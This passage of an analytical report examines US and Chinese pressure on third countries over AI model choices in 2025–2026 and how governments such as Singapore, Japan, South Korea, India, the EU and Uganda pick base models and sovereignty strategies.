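In June 2026, 35 governments signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It supports innovation in "trusted AI models", both open and closed, but does not define "trusted", so Washington could later argue that the word excludes Chinese models, and a signatory could just as easily argue that it does not.

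Partners that signed the Pax Silica declaration still pursued more independence. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the initiative as an opportunity for European business, but the EU continued to defend digital sovereignty. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, called that goal "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

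The State Department prepared a much blunter demand in August. Reuters saw a draft letter telling the 35 signatories, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Under its terms, countries that also joined a competing initiative would be excluded from Pax Silica and its shared investment opportunities. The obvious target was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had launched in July. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether officials might change it first, and there is no public sign that it was sent.

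The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) likens the letter to the campaign against Huawei, with allies again having to remove one supplier. The comparison goes too far, because in the published extracts governments are asked to choose between two organisations. A country could stay out of WAICO and still use DeepSeek in every ministry.

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both the American and Chinese AI groupings. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that the country's two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips and that its main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights published by Meta. Kazakhstan has come under the most public American pressure over AI, even though it built its flagship models on an American base. In late October it was still in both groupings, and work continued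 on a data centre that its government says will hold 100,000 advanced chips.

American diplomats also had to defend their own country's models. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that after the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats talking points to counter the idea of an American "kill switch". Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that calls for sovereignty after the order would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

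### How has Beijing answered?

China has mostly answered restrictions on its models with complaints. When South Korea, Australia and others restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, China's foreign ministry said Beijing never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, and objected to treating trade and technology as political or security issues. China's embassy in Washington gave a similar reply to the draft letter. State media went further. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) called the American demand coercive and "doomed to fail".

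China is not publicly known to have imposed a trade penalty on any country for banning a Chinese AI model, although quiet pressure would be hard for outsiders to see. Fear of Chinese retaliation has, however, already led EU governments to soften their plans to restrict Chinese telecoms equipment. The difference may be because a Chinese company loses a large contract when an operator removes its radios, but very little when a ministry deletes a free model.

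Beijing also offers rewards. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that WAICO grew from 29 members to 38 between July and August 2026. China has promised members easier technology exports without insisting that they give up American technology. Kazakhstan's president sat beside Xi at the Shanghai conference that July, three weeks after Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. China gives up little by tolerating this, and its tolerance makes the American demand look worse.

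### Has a model alone ever led to a penalty?

Comparing the cases by what each government used gives a fairly consistent pattern:

| Case | Base of the model | What else was involved | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2023–24 | No model at issue | Huawei and other Chinese partners | Threat of punishment, then support for Microsoft's investment |
| Malaysia, May 2025 | Chinese | Huawei chips | Public criticism |
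| UAE, from September 2025 | Chinese until January 2026 | American chips | Chip approvals and better export status |
| Singapore, late 2025 | Chinese | Alibaba's technical support | Admission to Pax Silica |
| Kazakhstan, 2026 | American | Membership of WAICO | Draft threat of exclusion |

No government in these cases is known to have suffered diplomatically just for using a rival's model. American criticism or threats came when a country was also using Chinese chips, working closely with Chinese companies or joining a Chinese organisation.

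Washington's silence about K2 Think probably reflected tolerance more than ignorance. The press had immediately reported that the model was built on Qwen, and the Commerce Department was examining G42 closely at the time because it had to decide on the chips. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for silence about obscure projects. But officials may also have objected in private, a possibility to take seriously because G42's 2023 understanding with the department stayed secret until April 2024.

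A government that announced a Qwen-based national model today might meet less tolerance. K2 Think and the first Qwen-based SEA-LION both appeared in 2025, before the State Department's cable, the release of Kimi K3 and the American accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

The UAE and Singapore are too few cases to support a general rule. If Washington had a 50% chance of penalising any government that built on a Chinese model, two governments would both escape a quarter of the time. Both countries are also unusually valuable partners. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that bargains over access to advanced AI are most workable for countries that have something the United States wants. A poorer country with less to offer might not get the same leniency.

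### Will the pressure grow?

The best reason to expect more pressure is that Washington already has the means to apply it. Countries that want to train or serve large models need American chips, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to their sale. It already requires some overseas data centres to identify their customers. It could also require them to declare which models they host, and threaten to stop further chip sales if they lied. The department would not have to find every model derived from a rival's, because buyers who hid one would risk losing further chip sales.

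The motive is also getting stronger. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official who now works for a congressional commission on China, told Axios that wide adoption of Chinese AI in poorer countries could create a "Huawei model on steroids". She was concerned that China often supplies the infrastructure with the model, free or at much lower cost. The campaign against Huawei also began with warnings, and it took years to lead to bans.

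Others doubt that the methods used against Huawei can work on software. In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, García-Herrero (2026) argues that governments can separate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete split. Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026) likewise describes models as much harder to control across a whole country.

A government that promised to keep Chinese models out would have to check products from thousands of companies for renamed derivatives of those models, usually without access to the weights. Washington would also be asking allies to ban something that is legal for American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash.

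The difficulty of tracing a model's origin protects private companies much more than governments. A state usually publicises its national model and often names the model it was built on, so American officials can object without a forensic test. Ministries' software and government-backed clouds are nearly as visible. Future pressure will therefore probably fall on public projects first, whatever models the country's companies use. American officials might not have noticed Malaysia's eight chips and downloaded model if a minister had not called them a national declaration.

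## How do third countries choose between AI suppliers?

Malaysia's deputy minister defended her country's small DeepSeek project as a step towards AI sovereignty, and many other governments describe their plans the same way. The term has no agreed meaning. Taken literally, it would require a state to control its own models, data, cloud services and chips, which no country does. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, points out that even the most advanced economies rely on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment.

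Most researchers therefore use a weaker meaning of AI sovereignty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "partial sovereignty" because real AI stacks mix domestic and foreign parts. Stanford FSI prefers "AI agency", a country's ability to make choices that serve its own interests. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as balancing autonomy and interdependence. In practice, a government has to decide which kinds of dependence it can accept and which it will pay to avoid.

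### Four strategies and their costs

A government can commit to a single supplier, or to suppliers from a single country. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, for which CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion, runs on Oracle's platform and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. A poorer government can commit much more cheaply by subscribing to one company's chatbot. It doesn't have to build anything, but it has no backup if the supplier leaves.

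Using several suppliers costs more in contracts and testing, but it lets the government keep working if one of them raises its prices or cuts it off. The protection is weak if all the suppliers answer to the same state, as Japan found in June 2026 when OpenAI also limited access to its newest model. Indonesia has spread its risks more widely. Its Sahabat-AI models had help from Google Cloud, Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen and China's Tsinghua University, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*.

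Adapting open weights into a national model is cheap by the standards of government technology projects. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, puts Singapore's national programme at S$70 million, or a little over US$50 million, which pays for both SEA-LION and a second model family, MERaLiON. The computing for one large version of SEA-LION cost about $35,000, according to the earlier estimate. The state can keep any version it has made, but it depends on a foreign developer for the next base model.

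Training from scratch removes that dependence but costs much more. South Korea's A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom released in December 2025, has 519 billion parameters. CNAS reports that its main training took about 73 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, later increased to 1,536. That is between 1.8 million and 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $7 million to $11 million at the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier for SEA-LION. This is 200 to 300 times the estimate for SEA-LION, and it excludes salaries, data and failed experiments.

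Most governments could afford to train a model from scratch once, but doing so every few months to keep up with the leading developers is much harder. About two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

| Strategy | Main cost | What it protects against | What dependence remains |
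|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to one supplier | Subscriptions, or billions for a local cloud | The risk of a failed national project | Model, cloud and chips |
| Mix several suppliers | Extra contracts and repeated testing | One supplier's price rise, failure or ban | New versions from each supplier, and often the same chips |
| Adapt open weights | Data, staff and modest computing | Withdrawal of a model already downloaded | The next base model, and chips |
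| Train from scratch | Millions for each large model, and more to keep up | Loss of foreign base models, and anything hidden in them | Chips, and methods developed abroad |

None of these strategies gets rid of American chips. A state that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies usually fills it with American hardware. Nvidia has a 92% share in the analyst firm Counterpoint Research's index of national language models (Einstein, 2026, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*). CNAS finds Nvidia's chips in only 45% of national infrastructure projects, but it counts data centres rather than models, and for many of those projects the choice of chips is not public.

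### What are national models built on?

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published in April and updated in August, is the best public count of government-backed AI projects. It covers 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union, leaving out the United States and China. To be included, a project must have government backing in the form of both a formal document, such as a contract or a law, and money or other resources. It must also aim to serve a national interest and involve real investment in computing, models or data. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Projects announced before December 2022 count only if they later received new investment in AI.

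Researchers took the index's details from government publications, company documents, Hugging Face and the press. They admit that they may have missed projects without sources in English or easily translated languages, and that some announced projects may never happen. They also excluded contracts mainly for ready-made access to a commercial model. The index therefore provides little information about simple government subscriptions to ChatGPT, which are probably the most common form of dependence.

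The index's co-author Pablo Chavez published the fullest breakdown of base models in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, using data from January 2026. Some projects used several base models, so the 23 projects that adapted existing models named 36 between them:

| Origin | Base models named | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Llama, Gemma and Whisper | 23 |
| France | Mistral, including Mixtral | 7 |
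| China | Qwen | 5 |
| Not itemised | | 1 |

Another 21 projects had trained a model from scratch, including four that also adapted a foreign one.

By June the number of model projects had grown from 50 to about 63, and the American share of foreign base models had fallen from nearly two-thirds to about three-fifths. Llama, the most popular base model, appeared in 14 projects, the same number as in January. If CNAS counted the same way both times, Llama gained no new projects in half a year. The last new project to use Mistral was Poland's PLLuM, announced in February 2025.

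Almost no projects used Chinese base models at first. One new project adopted Qwen in each quarter of 2025, and by mid-2026 Qwen was in use in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan has Llama-based models, but it also has a national model, AlemLLM, built with help from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly based on that company's closed model.

These lists go out of date quickly because a project can change its base model without changing its name. The Emirates' K2 Think, for example, dropped Qwen in January 2026. Chavez also dates the use of Qwen in Singapore's SEA-LION project to 2023, the year the project started, but it did not adopt Qwen until 2025.

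The trend towards training from scratch is harder to measure. CNAS says that such projects have roughly doubled every year and now make up about 40% of all model projects. But its interactive page lists 21 out of about 63, or a third, and Chavez had already counted 21 in January. The number clearly rose during 2025, but the evidence that it kept rising in 2026 is weak.

### Singapore keeps several bases

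Headlines such as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) made Singapore's adoption of Qwen look like a change of sides. Four months earlier, digital minister Josephine Teo had said that Singapore was not using DeepSeek in its own AI development (Fortune, 2025).

However, SEA-LION uses models from several countries rather than replacing one country's with another's. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* lists editions of version 4 based on Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Switzerland's Apertus. Version 4.5, released in May 2026, had one edition based on Qwen3.6 and another on Gemma 4, according to Montalan (2026), a member of the team. The Nemotron edition was out by September. In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships, calls this a "multi-architectural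 strategy" and says it will expand.

AI Singapore built the Qwen edition on an Alibaba model and trained version 4.5 partly by distilling a much larger Qwen model, so Alibaba's influence extends beyond the base model. AI Singapore also warns users that it has not trained the model for safety and that they must do so themselves, so the national label does not mean that the state has checked everything in the model.

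Third countries have given consistent reasons for their choices. In *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit* (Teo, 2026), the minister says buyers should care more about whether a product performs well, is affordable, and is secure and resilient than about whether it comes from "country A or country B". She also wants buyers to know what they would do if a service disappeared. She spoke five days after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

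In July a member of parliament asked how Singapore would protect itself from another such order. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered that the most advanced models account for a small part of demand and that capable alternatives already exist for most uses. It promised to keep working with several providers but did not promise to secure access to the best models. It expects export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping that access.

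### Japan and South Korea pay for their own

Japan is following several strategies at once. Its Digital Agency runs an AI system called GENAI in a trial for 180,000 government employees. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a test of models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese provider approved for the government's shared cloud. Between September and November 2026, employees were to compare these models' answers with those from others already in the system, without knowing which was which. The agency wants to support Japan's technological independence and give domestic developers a steady customer. But "domestic" is used loosely here too, since Fujitsu developed its Takane models with the Canadian company Cohere.

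A much larger project began in April 2026, when SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda founded a joint venture, now called Noetra, to train Japanese models for industry and robots. The venture planned to apply for support from a public programme worth 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion) over five years, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. DigiTimes links the effort to Japanese companies' growing reliance on models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

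Noetra has 44 investors and aims to build a reasoning model first, then one that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. It plans to open a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips in June 2028. NEC's chief executive justified the venture partly on economic security grounds, but the venture's timetable depends on an American supplier. SoftBank, meanwhile, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

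Some publicly supported Japanese models also appear to be based on Chinese models. Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March under GENIAC, a government programme for AI developers, and called it Japan's largest high-performance model. The technology blog KOCPC recounts that, within a day, developers noticed that the model's configuration file named DeepSeek V3 and that the two models' dimensions matched. According to Coinlive, Rakuten had said only that it built on work from the open-source community. The file shows that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, but not that it started from DeepSeek's weights.

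Nomura Research Institute, another GENIAC participant, is more open about its method, telling GENIAC that it builds on several open models to avoid dependence. Japan's choice therefore looks different at each level, with the state promoting domestic models while companies use whatever foreign weights suit them.

South Korea has tried to make its companies train their own weights. Its national model contest rewards teams that start from scratch (an earlier section describes the contest's disputes over Chinese components). A.X K1's developers say they want to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models" and build a model that understands Korean language and culture. They released it under Apache 2.0, so a company in another country could build on it.

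Even A.X K1 draws on Chinese research. It uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, and has 61 layers, like DeepSeek V3. Nobody can withdraw a published design, so using one doesn't create the kind of dependence that a hosted service does. But a state that trains its own model still gains much from other countries' openness.

### India separates building from buying

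India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. The government's $1.1 billion IndiaAI Mission supports Sarvam AI, whose largest model has 105 billion parameters and focuses on Indian languages. Sarvam built an earlier model, Sarvam-M, by adapting foreign weights from Mistral, but it now trains its own models from scratch. It showed the new models at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, where the publicly funded BharatGen project showed Param2, also trained from scratch.

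The Indian government is less independent when it buys services. Sacra notes that its platforms still run on Amazon's cloud. India's rules for officials concern where data goes more than which country made the model. In early 2025, a finance ministry order kept both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices. In the same week, the technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers. These positions are consistent because a copy of the model running on an Indian server sends no data to China.

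### Europe has a supplier of its own

Unlike most third countries, the European Union has a strong developer, Mistral, under its own jurisdiction. Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects built on Mistral's weights. But during 2025, while European politicians talked constantly about digital sovereignty, most new public projects trained their own models. Spain has ALIA, and the EU is funding OpenEuroLLM, a joint effort to cover European languages.

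Part of the reason may be Mistral's performance. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, CFG, a Brussels research organisation, put the company's models six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and said they cost more per token. It also warned against relying on any single developer. European governments still buy from Mistral in other ways, including through national cloud projects, where its role is growing. Europe's bigger handicap is its lack of computing power. CFG estimates that the EU has 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States.

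Switzerland, outside the EU, took openness further than any of them. In September 2025, two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training code and data as well as the weights, so users can examine what went into the model, which they cannot do with Qwen or Llama. Apertus is far weaker than the best models, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Like most of its competitors, Apertus was trained on Nvidia chips.

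### Uganda adapts what it can get

Few African governments could afford a model like A.X K1. Nearly 80% of national AI activity in Africa and Central Asia involves adapting open models, according to Counterpoint figures in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models on Qwen3 in 2025 to serve the country's many languages, most of which commercial chatbots handle badly. Egypt's national project, which was added to the index in 2026, also uses Qwen.

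Users of a free base model still need computers to run it on. The University of Cape Town is building a shared computing centre for African researchers with a grant of 71 million rand, about $4.2 million. British and Canadian public bodies are paying for the wider programme. The centre is meant to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third. Its director wants African researchers to be able to do more than "consume what is built elsewhere", but for now they will depend on foreign donors as well as foreign hardware.

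### What explains the choice of base?

Countries adapt existing models instead of training their own because it is cheaper. Price doesn't explain which base model they choose, since Llama, Gemma and Qwen are all free to download, and models of similar size cost about the same to run.

Language quality has more influence. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, AI Singapore's William Tjhi says that Gemma's tokenizer suits the region's languages better than other models' tokenizers do. The SEA-LION edition built on Qwen3 ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on AI Singapore's regional test. But AI Singapore later chose Nemotron, whose tokenizer suits some of those languages poorly, so language quality was evidently one of several considerations.

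Licence terms have probably mattered less than lawyers would expect. Llama is the most common base model, although its licence is stricter than Apache 2.0 or MIT. The licence requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission and sets rules for naming derivatives. Llama's early start better explains its popularity, because it had few serious rivals in 2023. Licence terms matter more to a state that wants others to build on its model. Of the 50 projects in Chavez's count, 26 used permissive licences and 11 attached conditions.

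When models are of similar quality, a country may choose the one that comes with more practical help. Alibaba supported the Qwen edition of SEA-LION, Google Cloud supported the Gemma edition, and Nvidia supported the Nemotron edition. Using Nvidia's chips gives a country little reason in itself to choose American models, since Qwen also runs well on them. Hardware would become important to the choice only if Washington made chip sales conditional on which models buyers use.

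Distrust best explains why some countries train models from scratch, the most expensive choice. CNAS (2026) argues that many countries are preparing for Washington to change the rules, restrict access or exploit their dependence. Korean and Japanese developers talk about reliance and economic security without naming a country. Most of the rise in training from scratch came before the June 2026 order against Anthropic, so the order cannot have caused it. The order may have strengthened governments' existing fear, and later editions of the index should show whether it did.

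### Do American allies choose differently?

Of the six countries that CNAS links to Chinese base models, only Thailand has a defence treaty with the United States. The Emirates and Singapore are close security partners without one. No NATO member appears on the list, and neither do Japan, South Korea or Australia. This suggests that US allies avoid building nationally branded models on Chinese weights.

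American allies often choose something other than an American model. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland chose a French base model, while Italy, Germany, Spain, Japan and South Korea have all trained models from scratch. Wealth may explain much of this. Switzerland and India, which are not American allies, also train their own, while Greece, a NATO member with a smaller budget, adapted the American model Llama. Saudi Arabia, Chile and Indonesia also adapted Llama, though Indonesia has no defence treaty with Washington that would explain its choice.

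The comparison is also incomplete because CNAS can count only the bases that developers disclose, and around 20 model projects disclose neither a base nor training from scratch. A company in an allied country has more reason than one in Uganda to keep quiet about a Chinese base. Rakuten's silence about DeepSeek, and Naver's use of Alibaba's vision encoder in a Korean national project, suggest that the difference between allies and others is smaller than the index shows.

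### Do Chinese weights make a country more independent?

CNAS finds that most countries think of sovereignty in AI models as being able to run, change and govern them at home, without relying on a foreign company's API or licence terms. By that standard, a ministry becomes more independent when it replaces a hosted American model with its own downloaded copy of Qwen.

CFG disagrees, arguing that uncritical adoption of Chinese open weights "simply substitutes one dependency for another", because Europe would still be using models it had not made. It adds that the weights are only part of a useful service. An adopter also needs engineers, safety tools and somewhere to run the model, and a country without these may end up buying them from foreign companies.

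CFG is right about the future supply of models but overstates the dependence the ministry would take on in exchange. The ministry would depend on Alibaba for improvements, which China's draft export rules could one day affect, but not for its daily work. If it hosted the model itself and checked the answers for political bias, it would be less exposed than before. A country that moved from its own copy of Llama to its own copy of Qwen would gain no such independence, since it controlled the old copy just as fully.

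Using a second base model from a different country reduces the remaining risk more than choosing between the United States and China does. Supply is uncertain from both countries, since Alibaba has closed its best model and Meta has hesitated over its own releases. But there are new American options, including Nemotron, Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, which The Business Times says costs less to use than many competitors. Singapore can also use Apertus, though it would lose much quality.

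Some governments would like an organised alternative to both powers, which Stanford FSI calls a "third stack". Middle-sized countries would agree on common standards and pool their spending on open models and varied hardware. CFG wants the EU to direct part of its roughly €2 trillion in yearly public procurement towards European open-weight developers, except where closed models are clearly better. Stanford FSI doubts that many states could coordinate for long, and expects Washington to offer members separate deals to break up the group.

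Open models also cannot yet replace the best closed ones for every purpose. Singapore's ministry named advanced research and cybersecurity as fields where access to frontier models helps. The member of parliament had asked how far behind the frontier the country could accept being, and the ministry gave no figure.
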